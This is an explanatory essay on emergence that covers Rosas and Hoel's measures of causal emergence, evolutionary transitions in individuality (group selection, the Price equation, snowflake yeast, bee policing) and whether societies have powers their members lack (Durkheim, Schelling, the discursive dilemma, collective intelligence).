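Rosas and colleagues start from how a system actually behaves instead of setting it to each state equally often. They call a feature of the whole system causally emergent if it provides information about the future that no single part provides.

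A hypothetical machine contains three coins, and every arrangement of heads and tails is equally likely at the start. Every minute, the machine rearranges the coins at random but keeps the parity of the number of heads (whether it is even or odd) the same.

Looking at all three coins lets us predict their parity a minute later exactly, which is 1 bit of information, while looking at only one or two doesn't help at all. Even after looking at all three, we can't predict how any particular coin will land any better than before. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, because the parity predicts its own future value without predicting any individual coin.

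They define downward causation using a different rule. Suppose the parity now determines how the first coin lands next, and the other two land at random. All three coins together perfectly predict how the first coin lands next, but no coin does so alone.

Working out exactly which information the parts share is difficult in large systems, so Rosas and colleagues also give a simpler test. For a feature V of the whole, they calculate

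Ψ = (information V gives about its own future) − (sum of the information each part gives about V's future).

In the first machine, the parity gives 1 bit and each coin gives 0, so Ψ is 1 bit. A positive value is enough to show causal emergence as they define it, but a negative value doesn't rule it out.

The definition of "emergence" used here requires V to provide no information about the future beyond what the complete state of the parts provides, so the parity adds nothing to the coins and the rule that connects them. "Downward causation" in this sense is therefore compatible with Carroll's argument that the equations for the parts are already complete. The test does rule out predicting the whole by studying its parts one at a time.

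The result also depends on what we count as a part. We can describe the three coins by the first coin, the second coin and the parity, which together determine how the third coin landed. The parity is then one of the parts, and in the first machine it is no longer emergent. Rosas and colleagues accept this and say that their theory always measures emergence relative to a chosen set of parts.

Hoel mainly objects that this method measures prediction instead of causation. Suppose each lamp in a ring copies the lamp before it, and the lamps always start switched off. Nothing varies, so the information is zero, even though turning on one lamp would turn on the next. Rosas and colleagues can reply that their calculations also work on data from experiments in which someone switches the lamps. With observational data, though, a positive score can come from a cause or from something that merely predicts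 the effect.

### Tests on simulations and animals

Rosas and colleagues first tried their test on Conway's Game of Life. On a grid of 225 cells, they placed two small patterns facing each other, varied their types and positions, and ran the rules for 1,000 steps. They took V to be the types of pattern present. V scored 0.99 for information about its own future, and the scores for the individual cells added up to about 0.41, so Ψ was 0.58. V also gave almost no information about any single cell at the end. The patterns therefore pass the test even though the rules for cells completely determine every collision.

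Next they simulated flocks of ten birds. Each bird flew towards the centre of the flock, turned to match its neighbours and avoided the nearest one. V was the position of the flock's centre. Ψ was positive when the birds avoided each other moderately. It was negative when avoidance was strong, because the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. It was also negative when there was no avoidance, because the birds circled together. Each one then gave much the same information about the centre, and the test subtracted that shared information ten times, once for each bird.

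They also analysed recordings from 64 electrodes on the left side of a macaque's brain while it reached for things. They trained a program to estimate the position of the monkey's wrist from the recordings, and used this estimate as V. Over an interval of 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275, and it stayed positive for intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds.

They couldn't use the wrist's real position, because the electrodes don't record everything that determines it. *Reconciling emergences* explains that without this requirement, anything that predicts its own future but is independent of the recordings would pass the test, so a clock on the laboratory wall would count as emerging from the monkey's brain. The result is good evidence that information about movement is spread across many electrodes. It is weaker evidence about nerve cells, because each electrode picks up the combined activity of a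 great many of them.

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for the repeated subtraction of shared information. If all ten birds provide the same information, the original test subtracts it ten times, so the simplest correction adds it back nine times. They apply their method to simulated flocks and to recordings of fish swimming in schools of ten.

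| Group | Ψ without correction | Ψ after the simplest correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simulated birds, stronger avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Real fish, average of six recordings | −0.01 | 0.98 |

With the full correction, the birds that circled together scored highest, which overturns the earlier impression that emergence peaks at moderate avoidance. A negative score on these tests is inconclusive, so Sas and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the fish show no downward causation because their score for it stayed negative.

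The correction also has a weakness. Suppose two coins lie on a table and never move, and V is how both coins landed. V gives 2 bits about its own future and each coin gives 1 bit, so Ψ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which seems right since the coins are unrelated. But Sas and colleagues measure shared information by the smallest amount that any part provides, which here is 1 bit. Adding that back gives the coins a score of 1 bit, even though they share nothing.

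They chose this rule because it is quick to calculate and behaves much like other rules when the data follow bell curves. Fish in a school move in very similar ways, so much of their information is probably shared. Still, the corrected scores could be too high, and it would help to test whether the new ranking of the flocks holds under other rules.

### Protein networks

Ross McKenzie's survey *Emergence* describes a much larger application of effective information, in which Brennan Klein and colleagues studied maps of protein interactions in over 1,800 species. They imagined a walker on each map who steps at random from one protein to any protein that interacts with it. They then looked for groups of proteins that they could each replace with a single point to raise the effective information of the walk.

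They found such groups, and the effect was stronger in eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) than in bacteria and archaea. Proteins inside the groups were also more resilient than those outside. Klein and colleagues suggest that evolution may favour networks that are noisy at a small scale but reliable at a larger one, because the noise makes them harder to disrupt.

With so many species, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of a few unusual networks. But no walker exists in a cell, and a line on the map shows that two proteins interact, not that one controls the other. The scores also depend on the walker starting at every point equally often, so grouping proteins changes the experiment, just as grouping the cat's rooms did. The comparison between species could reflect a real difference in how their networks are arranged, but it isn't evidence that groups of proteins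 do things that the proteins and their interactions don't.

### From a better description to a new power

We can use a high score on Hoel's measure to decide which details to ignore. A neighbour deciding whether to let the cat out of the shed doesn't need to know which room it would otherwise be in. A doctor who could find a reliable large-scale description of a gene network might learn which groups of genes to target with a drug. Renormalisation gives physicists a similar reason to ignore detail, but it also explains why the detail stops mattering.

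The score depends on how much uncertainty the detailed description contains. If we also recorded the cat's hunger and every noise in the house, its movements between rooms might no longer look random, and grouping the rooms would help less. If each detailed state led to exactly one next state and no two led to the same one, no coarser description could score higher. Hoel accepts this but replies that such a description might have to cover the whole universe, leaving nobody outside to intervene, and that scientists hardly ever work with anything like it. This is a good defence of the measure as a tool for scientists, but it means a high score may reflect what a model leaves out.

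Hoel also says that causal emergence can occur when the larger scale is completely reducible to the smaller one. He still hopes the theory will help explain free will, which he thinks requires people to be top-heavy systems, whose psychological states contribute most to what they do. Nobody has calculated these contributions for a whole person. A top-heavy result would be evidence that beliefs and desires are an efficient way to predict and influence behaviour, but it wouldn't show that they move any particle in a way that physics can't account for.

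The measure also does not favour larger scales in general. Grouping the kitchen, hall and study improves the description of the cat, but adding the shed to the group leaves only one state, which gives no information about where the cat will be.

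## How groups of cells and organisms become individuals

An animal's body can control its cells because of how they evolved. Their ancestors were single-celled organisms that lived separately, and over many generations the descendants came to reproduce only as parts of bodies.

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called changes of this kind major transitions in evolution. Their list included the linking of separate genes into chromosomes, the origin of cells with a nucleus, and the origins of many-celled organisms and insect colonies. They described these events both as changes in how living things store and pass on information and as changes after which things that once reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of something larger.

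The two descriptions don't fit all the same events. Human societies with language fit the first but not the second, a common criticism that *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* repeats. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, still includes them on a revised list. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use only the second description and add a condition. A group becomes a new individual when its members can no longer reproduce outside it and have so little conflict that natural selection shapes the group as a unit.

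### Like and unlike parts

Some transitions unite parts of the same kind. Multicellular organisms began when cells stayed together after dividing, and insect colonies began when offspring stayed with their mother. The parts all do much the same thing at first and divide the labour only later, so the early benefit has to come from something like size, which makes a clump of cells harder to swallow.

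Other transitions unite parts that already differ. The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two kinds of microbe, one of which became the mitochondria. Aphids depend on *Buchnera*, bacteria that live inside them and make nutrients missing from plant sap.

The biologist David Queller called unions of similar parts fraternal and unions of different parts egalitarian. According to Szathmáry, kinship is the main check on conflict in fraternal unions, because a cell that helps its relatives helps to copy its own genes. Partners in egalitarian unions lack this kinship and need a fair chance to reproduce instead. An aphid passes its *Buchnera* on to its young, so the bacteria leave more descendants when the aphid does.

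The Hawaiian bobtail squid has a looser partnership with the glowing bacteria it picks up from seawater. It expels any that don't glow, which keeps the bacteria useful. But either partner can reproduce without the other, so West and colleagues don't count the pair as a new individual.

### Selection within and between groups

In any group of cooperating parts, a member that benefits from the others' cooperation without contributing leaves more offspring than its neighbours, so cooperation should disappear.

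Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. Everyone leaves more offspring in a group with more cooperators, but cooperators leave fewer than defectors in the same group. If p is the cooperators' share of a group, each defector leaves 1 + 2p offspring and each cooperator leaves 0.7 + 2p.

| Group | Offspring of cooperators | Offspring of defectors | Cooperators' new share |
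| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% cooperators | 80 × 2.3 = 184 | 20 × 2.6 = 52 | 78% |
| 20% cooperators | 20 × 1.1 = 22 | 80 × 1.4 = 112 | 16% |
| Both together | 206 | 164 | 56% |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises overall, from 50% to about 56%, because the group with more cooperators grows faster.

An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the two effects. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* gives it for individuals, and the same form works for groups of equal size:

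change in overall share = Cov(W, P) / w + E(W × ΔP) / w.

P is the cooperators' share of a group, ΔP is the change in that share, W is the group's average number of offspring per member, and w is the average of W over all groups. E is the average over groups. Cov, the covariance, measures how much groups with a high P tend to have a high W.

Here W is 2.36 in the first group and 1.34 in the second, so w is 1.85. Each group's W differs from the average by 0.51 and its P by 0.3, in the same direction, which makes the covariance 0.51 × 0.3 = 0.153. W × ΔP comes to −0.048 in both groups. Dividing by 1.85 gives

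0.083 − 0.026 = 0.057.

Selection between groups adds 8.3 percentage points to the cooperators' share, and selection within groups removes 2.6.

This success doesn't last if the groups simply keep growing apart. The cooperators' overall share peaks at about 66% after four generations and then falls, because by then more than nine in ten individuals live in the first group, where defectors are gaining. Cooperation survives in the long run only if something keeps producing groups that differ. The way in which groups form therefore matters a great deal:

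| Cooperators in the two groups | Effect between groups | Effect within groups | Overall share after one generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | −4.1 points | 46% |
| 80% and 20% | +8.3 points | −2.6 points | 56% |
| 100% and 0% | +23.0 points | 0 | 73% |

In the last row, no defector has a cooperator to exploit. A group whose members all descend from one cell is close to this case.

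### Selecting whole cages of hens

Farmers usually breed from the hens that lay the most eggs. In a crowded cage this can backfire, because a hen may lay well partly by pecking and bullying the others. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected whole cages instead. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*.

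| Selected line, in shared cages | At the start | Generation 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths in a year | 68% (generation 2) | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in a year | 169 | 348 |
| Chance that a living hen lays on a given day | 52% | 68% |
| Eggs in a year per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer. Their survival time roughly doubled, while their laying rate rose by about a third. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

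He also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, and 9.1% of those hens died in the year of the sixth generation. The selected hens survived in shared cages about as well as ordinary hens did alone. The unselected line doesn't show how ordinary hens would have done in shared cages that year, so better conditions may explain some of the fall in deaths, though probably not most of it.

The experiment is good evidence that group selection can work quickly, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* lists the conditions that help: small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and no survivors from groups that fail. A breeder can arrange all of these, but they rarely occur together in the wild. Close kinship isn't always necessary, though. Michael Wade put flour beetles into groups at random and selected whole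 groups for larger or smaller populations. Group selection worked in both directions, while selecting individual beetles did not.

### Yeast that stays together

A team led by William Ratcliff at Georgia Tech is trying to watch a new kind of body evolve in brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Deleting one gene, ACE2, stops daughter cells from separating from their mothers, so the cells form branching clusters called snowflakes. When a cluster becomes too crowded, a branch breaks off and starts a new cluster.

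In 2018 the team set up 15 yeast populations. Five couldn't use oxygen, five had to use it, and five could use it but didn't depend on it. Every day the yeast grow in liquid, then the researchers let them settle and transfer the fastest-sinking clusters, which are mostly the largest, to fresh liquid.

*De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) describes the first 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. In the populations that couldn't use oxygen, the average radius of a cluster grew from 16 to 434 micrometres, and the number of cells from about 100 to about 450,000. The clusters also went from weaker than gelatine to as tough as wood. Their cells had become longer, which at first reduced crowding. Later, the branches wrapped around each other, so a cluster held together even when some of its bonds broke. Clusters in the other ten populations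 grew only about sixfold in volume, apparently because oxygen couldn't reach cells deep inside a large cluster.

Separate clusters might have been sticking together instead of growing. To check, the team mixed red and green versions of one evolved strain and grew them together for five days. All 70 clusters they examined were a single colour.

By 2025 the experiment had reached 1,000 days. Tong, Datta and colleagues found in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (2025) that all ten populations that didn't depend on oxygen had doubled their genomes within the first 50 days. Yeast with extra chromosomes usually lose them within a few hundred generations, but these kept them for nearly 5,000. Doubled genomes make cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger. When the researchers engineered yeast with doubled genomes and mixed them with ordinary snowflakes,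 the engineered yeast's share rose from 53% to 82% in three days of selection for fast sinking.

Large clusters also gained an ability that no gene was selected to provide. Diffusion alone should not carry enough nutrients to cells deep inside a cluster larger than about 50 micrometres. But Narayanasamy, Bingham and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast*, found that much larger clusters kept growing exponentially. As the yeast ferment sugar, the liquid around them becomes less dense and rises, drawing in fresh liquid from the sides. A cluster broken into small enough pieces produced no flow, while several small clusters pushed together did. The flow depends on the size of the whole, but ordinary fluid physics explains it, so it is weakly emergent.

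Snowflake clusters reproduce as clusters and pass on their size, so selection can act on them as units. Szathmáry distinguishes this from cases like the cooperators and defectors above, where a group's success is only the number of offspring its members leave. The yeast still lack much of what makes an animal an individual, since their cells haven't specialized in different tasks. Selection for fast sinking is also artificial and, according to *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, isn't meant to copy any particular pressure in nature.

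### What holds the parts in check

Snowflake yeast avoid most conflict between their cells without any special defence. Every cell in a branch descends from the cell at its base, so when the branch breaks off, the new cluster comes from a single cell. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* calls this a geometric consequence of the body plan. Cells with a mutation that makes them selfish soon end up in clusters of their own, where they can exploit only cells that carry the same mutation.

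Animals start from one cell too, the fertilised egg. West and colleagues report that multicellular life became obligatory only in lineages whose groups form when cells stay together after dividing. Slime moulds such as *Dictyostelium* form groups from cells that lived separately, and they still spend many generations as single cells. Yeast that clump together this way can grow large more easily than snowflake yeast, according to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, but evidence increasingly favours clonal growth as the basis for complex bodies.

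As a second safeguard, many animals set aside, early in development, the cells that will become eggs and sperm. A mutant skin cell may divide quickly, but its descendants can't enter the next generation. This separation helps but isn't essential, since plants form their reproductive cells late and still make large, complex bodies.

Insect colonies rely partly on policing. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat nearly all of these eggs. Relatedness explains why. It measures how much more likely than average a relative is to carry the same gene. A worker is related to her own sons by 0.5, to her brothers by 0.25, to a full sister's sons by 0.375 and to a half-sister's sons by 0.125. Since a honeybee queen mates with about a dozen males, most workers are half-sisters, and a typical worker is related to other workers' sons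 by only about 0.15. She therefore passes on more of her genes if the colony raises her brothers instead of other workers' sons.

Biologists disagree about how much policing contributed to the transitions themselves. West and colleagues give it a minor role, and Jacobus Boomsma argues that insect colonies with permanent worker castes arose only in families where the mother had one mate for life, leaving little conflict to suppress. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, agrees about the origin of many-celled bodies but not about colonies. If a worker replaced her mother as queen, the colony would raise the worker's offspring instead of her siblings. The worker is equally related to both, but her mother is only half as closely related to grandchildren as to offspring, so the two can conflict over who reproduces. Cells in a new body can't have this conflict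 because they are genetically identical.

Bourke also notes that we can't study lineages that conflict destroyed, which is a good reason not to read too much into the harmony of surviving species. Still, the pattern among living species is strong evidence that close kinship usually came first, and policing probably did more to keep colonies stable as they grew.

### Cancer

A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, and some copying errors are unavoidable when they divide. If a mutation makes a cell divide when it shouldn't, its descendants make up a growing share of the body's cells while damaging the body. In the Price equation, the term for selection within the group is then no longer zero.

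Bodies have defences against cancer. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some that don't. Selection between bodies can improve these defences over many generations, while most cancers die with the body they started in, so a new one usually has to evolve from scratch.

Some cancers outlive the animal in which they began. Tasmanian devils spread a facial tumour by biting each other, and its cells descend from those of one devil that died long ago. Part of that animal has become a separate parasite. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, place such tumours in the same category as viruses, which evolve by natural selection but need another organism's body to do so.

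### Counting genes instead of groups

Everything so far can also be described without saying that selection acts on groups. In the two-group example, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector in one with 32%. Cooperators therefore leave 0.7 + 2 × 0.68 = 2.06 offspring on average, and defectors leave 1 + 2 × 0.32 = 1.64. The cooperators' new share is 2.06 / (2.06 + 1.64), which is again 56%.

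William Hamilton stated the general condition in 1964. A gene for helping spreads if

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to others, and r is their relatedness. In the example, r is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, b is 2 and c is 0.3. Since 0.72 is greater than 0.3, cooperation spreads. It would fail if r were below 0.15, which would happen if the groups had, say, 65% and 35% cooperators.

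The same rule explains why it matters whether a mother has only one mate. Suppose a young female could either raise four offspring of her own or help her mother raise five more siblings. If she shares both parents with those siblings, her relatedness (r) is 0.5 to siblings and offspring alike. Multiplying r by the number of young gives 2.5 for helping and 2 for breeding, so selection favors helping. If her mother has two mates who father equal numbers of young, her average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.375. Helping then gives only 1.875, so selection favors breeding.

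Lehtonen shows in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* that the Price equation is a basis for both kinds of accounting. Both also fit the hens, since one can say that selection favoured peaceful cages, or that genes for peacefulness spread because they protected sisters who carried the same genes.

A positive between-group term in the Price equation doesn't prove that groups affect how their members reproduce. Suppose red cells always leave two offspring and blue cells always leave one, whatever their neighbours do. If two groups of equal size are 80% red and 20% red, the equation attributes 6 percentage points of the increase in the red cells' share to selection between groups, even though the mostly red group grows faster only because it contains more red cells.

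Groups still matter in the gene-centred account. In the first example, r depends on how cooperators are distributed among groups, and randomly shuffling individuals among the groups would reduce it to about zero. Grouping therefore makes a difference, in List and Menzies's sense, to which genes spread, but it adds no force to the births and deaths of individuals.

### Degrees of control

West and colleagues apply their two conditions to many kinds of group, including these:

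| Group | Do its members need it to reproduce? | Is conflict negligible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| Colony of *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Colony of social aphids | No | Yes |
| *Dictyostelium* slime mould | No | No |
| Human society | No | No |

*Melipona* larvae can develop into queens without the workers' help, and far more do so than the colony needs. The workers kill most of these queens. Social aphids have little conflict because they are clones, but the mothers can still breed without the soldiers. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces the debate over whether human societies are becoming individuals of this kind.

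In terms of control, a whole ranks above its parts when it can regulate what they do, especially whether they reproduce. Animals and honeybee colonies both do this, but the control consists of parts acting on other parts. Honeybee workers, for example, prevent other workers from having sons by eating their eggs, without orders from the queen. The colony matters because workers inherited this behaviour from colonies in which it was advantageous.

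This ranking doesn't follow size. A snowflake cluster has hundreds of thousands of cells but little control over any of them, while the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 1,000 body cells and a developmental programme that determines what nearly every one becomes. The ranking doesn't match the usual levels of composition either. A kidney contains cells and is part of an animal, but kidneys don't reproduce, so they aren't a level of selection. Suárez (2026), in *Levels and Hierarchies in Evolution*, likewise argues that levels of selection are ranked but don't nest inside each other.

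Selection can also reverse the evolution of larger clusters. Tong and colleagues took yeast from day 1,000 and grew 40 populations on solid agar, which favours small clusters. After 70 days, most had smaller clusters, and 22 had lost some of their extra chromosomes. In *Directed evolution for cell separation in natural isolates of budding yeast*, wild yeast selected for cell separation evolved smaller clusters within about 380 generations.

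Honeybee colonies can lose control much faster. Since about 1990, a single line of workers from South Africa's Cape honeybee has been invading the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. These workers lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, and the host workers fail to remove them. The invaders do little work, and as they multiply, the colony dies.

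## Whether societies have powers that their members lack

Human societies fail both of West and colleagues' tests for a new individual, which a honeybee colony passes, because people can have children without belonging to a nation and often compete within one. But a group might still have powers of its own without being a biological individual.

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought societies have powers that their members lack. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he defined social facts as ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside any one person and can constrain that person. His examples included language and money. No law forced Durkheim to speak French to his neighbours or use French coins, but he could hardly have lived in France without doing both, and the language and the currency existed before he was born.

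Durkheim's best-known case is suicide, which seems an unusually private act. In *Suicide* (1897) he compared yearly rates per million people:

| Country | 1866–70 | 1871–75 | 1874–78 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| England | 67 | 66 | 69 |
| France | 135 | 150 | 160 |
| Denmark | 277 | 258 | 255 |
| Saxony | 293 | 267 | 334 |

Different people killed themselves each year, but each country's suicide rate changed little. Durkheim concluded that every society has its own tendency to suicide, which acts on its members from outside. He explained much of the variation in rates by how closely a group binds its members together. Protestants had higher rates than Catholics, for example, which he attributed to Protestant churches being less tightly knit.

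A country's suicide rate can stay steady without a force acting on the country as a whole. Suppose each of 20 million people independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suicide in a given year. The expected number of deaths is 2,000, and the actual number typically differs from that by about √2,000, or 45, which is about 2%. The much higher rate in Saxony than in Italy still needs an explanation.

Durkheim's explanation for the religious difference in suicide rates may be wrong. In 1996 Frans van Poppel and Lincoln Day examined Dutch records from 1905 to 1910 and found that doctors and officials listed Catholics' deaths as sudden or of unknown cause more often than Protestants' deaths. This was enough to account for the whole gap in recorded suicide rates. Still, people who avoided recording a Catholic's death as suicide were probably following a shared norm, which is a social fact in Durkheim's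 sense.

### Explaining societies through individuals

The German sociologist Max Weber held that only individuals act with a purpose, so a sociologist who says that a state did something must mean that certain people acted in an organised way. This approach, called methodological individualism, doesn't assume that people are selfish or live in isolation.

In 1957, the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins distinguished two stages of explanation. He called explaining inflation by full employment "half-way", because it links one large-scale fact to another. A "rock-bottom" explanation would trace inflation to what workers, employers and shoppers believed and wanted, and to how their situations led them to push up wages and prices.

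Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, has criticized explanations that point only to a benefit by the same standard. One such explanation is that schools teach obedience because it is useful to employers. Even if it is, we still need to know how its usefulness keeps teachers teaching it. Employers might fund the schools, for example, or parents might demand lessons that help their children find jobs.

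Individualists can accept that the French language constrained Durkheim, but they would say the constraint came from other people, such as shopkeepers who wouldn't have understood him in another language. In the same way, honeybee workers keep each other from having sons without any further force from the colony.

### A street that sorts itself

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 how individual choices can produce a pattern that nobody intends. He placed two kinds of people along a line or on a board and let the dissatisfied ones move.

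A small version has 16 people in a street, eight red and eight blue. People are content if at least one next-door neighbour has their colour. Anyone else moves to the nearest place where they would be content, and the others shift along to make room.

```
Start         R R B R B B R R B B B R B B R R
First move    R R R B B B R R B B B R B B R R
Second move   R R R B B B R R B B B B B R R R
```

At the start, three people are discontented: the blue one in third place and the red ones in fourth and twelfth. The first move satisfies two of them, because three red people end up together when the blue person leaves. After the second move, everyone is content.

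Only two people have moved, but the number of matching pairs of neighbours has risen from 7 out of 15, the average for a random order, to 11. Nobody wanted this increase, and everyone would have been just as content with two reds, two blues, two reds and so on, which gives only 8 matching pairs. On large two-dimensional grids, people who want about 30% of their neighbours to be like them typically end up with 70% or more.

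McKenzie's survey *Emergence* uses segregation as an example of an emergent property, since one person can't be segregated alone. The emergence is weak, because the starting positions and the rule for moving fully determine the result. But the pattern can still limit what people can do. If one person in the final street tried to restore the original mix, their best move would leave 9 matching pairs.

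Schelling's model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any particular city. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income. In the first half of the twentieth century, many American house deeds barred Black buyers. Such deeds could segregate a city even if most residents preferred mixed streets.

### Can individual explanations replace social ones?

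Two cities can therefore be equally segregated for very different reasons. Keith Sawyer and Harold Kincaid have used multiple realisation of this kind to argue that social explanations are often irreplaceable. They accept that social facts depend on individuals. But people can make up a church or a bureaucracy in so many ways that a general law about churches may have no counterpart in terms of individual beliefs and actions. Kincaid adds that descriptions of individuals often include social facts. For example, we can't say that someone cashed a cheque without assuming that there are banks.

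Gresham's law, a favourite example in this debate, is the principle that bad money drives out good. In the 1960s the United States replaced its silver quarters with copper-nickel ones of the same official value. People spent the new coins and kept the silver ones. The same has happened with many other coins, and the people and metals involved had little in common.

An individualist has a good answer, which is that anyone who can pay a debt with either of two coins will usually keep the one worth more as metal. This explanation is as general as Gresham's law, and it refers only to what people want and know. So multiple realisation still allows general explanations about individuals, even though it rules out explanations that list every detail about each person.

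Kincaid's other point is harder to answer, because "debt" and "official value" are social terms. An individualist could define them by what people expect courts and shopkeepers to accept, but "court" and "shopkeeper" are social terms too. Nobody has shown that we can remove all such terms from a useful explanation.

Individualists also point out that social patterns can break down when people change their expectations. In the 1960s many economists thought that a government could buy lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. American unemployment averaged 4.5% in 1965, with inflation at about 1.6%. By 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was about 9%. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such patterns can't safely guide policy, because people change their behaviour when they learn what the government is doing. Explaining a pattern by what individuals do can help economists see when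 it will fail.

This supports looking for individual explanations, but it doesn't make every social cause redundant. A rumour that a bank is failing can start a run that would have happened whichever customers heard it first. In that case the spread of the rumour, rather than exactly who heard it, makes the difference in List and Menzies's sense.

### Three judges

Groups can also reach conclusions that most of their members reject. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, the defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

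| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, the majority's three answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. If each judge were equally likely to give any of the four possible pairs of answers to the first two questions, majorities would accept both premises and reject the conclusion about 9% of the time. This would rise towards 25% as the number of judges grew.

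The court could vote only on liability, but then it couldn't give reasons for its decision that a majority of the judges accept. Or it could vote on the two premises and draw its conclusion from the results, which would make the defendant liable even though two of the three judges disagree.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of individual judgements, count all members equally and treat every question in the same way. When the questions are connected as they are here, no such rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

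To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes depart from its members' majority view on a question. Suppose Judge C had agreed with B that there was a contract but no breach. Only A would think the defendant liable, as before. But a court that votes on the premises would now find no breach, so it would find the defendant not liable. The court's verdict differs between the two cases even though each judge's opinion on liability is the same.

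List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement on a question isn't a simple function of its members' judgements on that question. It still depends on their judgements on all the questions together, and on the voting rule. Anyone who knows these can work out the verdict, so the example gives the court no strongly emergent power. In the original case, Judge B, who thinks the defendant isn't liable, can even exploit the rule to get that result by falsely voting that there was no contract.

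Inconsistency matters more for a group that must act on its decisions over many years. A company can't sensibly promise to build a factory, refuse to borrow and refuse to spend its savings, even if a majority supports each decision. List and Pettit think the company can be an agent in its own right if its members make sure its decisions are consistent.

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) defines an agent as a system that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on the world to achieve them. A well-organised company or court can meet these conditions, but the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket do not. Two people carrying a piano downstairs act together, but we can explain what they do by their own intentions, without adding a third agent.

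List argues that group agents are real because successful theories, such as the economic theory of the firm, treat companies as having beliefs and goals. Appearing in a successful theory can't be enough on its own, since economists also model millions of households as one imaginary "representative consumer". List adds that we should look inside a group to see how its organisation lets it act as an agent. A company has meetings, votes and managers that make its decisions fit together, whereas households usually have nothing comparable. In *Group agency and social ontology*, on his website, List describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic".

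### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups, testing 699 people in two studies.

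In the first study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18%. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the two factors accounted for 44% and 20%.

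Each study ended with a harder task. The table shows how well two measures predicted a group's performance on it. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean the measure had no predictive value.

| Measure | Checkers against a computer (first study) | Architectural design (second study) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group's *c* score | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Members' average intelligence | 0.18 | 0.18 |

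Groups also had higher *c* scores when their members were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and when they had more women (0.23). The second result seemed to be largely due to women doing better on the eyes test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41).

The low correlations for average intelligence are less surprising than they look. With 40 groups, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.47. The averages of random groups of three also vary about 42% less than individual scores do, which makes them weaker predictors.

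Other researchers have had trouble finding the factor. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups and found that every attempt by independent researchers to reproduce the factor failed at least partly, while Woolley and co-authors succeeded every time. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes one of these failures, among groups that worked together online.

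Rowe and colleagues also combined the results on how well *c* predicts performance on separate tasks. The average correlation was 0.26, so *c* accounted for about 7% of the variation, compared with 27% of the variation in checkers performance in the original study. For average individual intelligence, the correlation was only 0.06, but just five samples measured it. Three earlier reviews of group performance had put that correlation at about 0.28.

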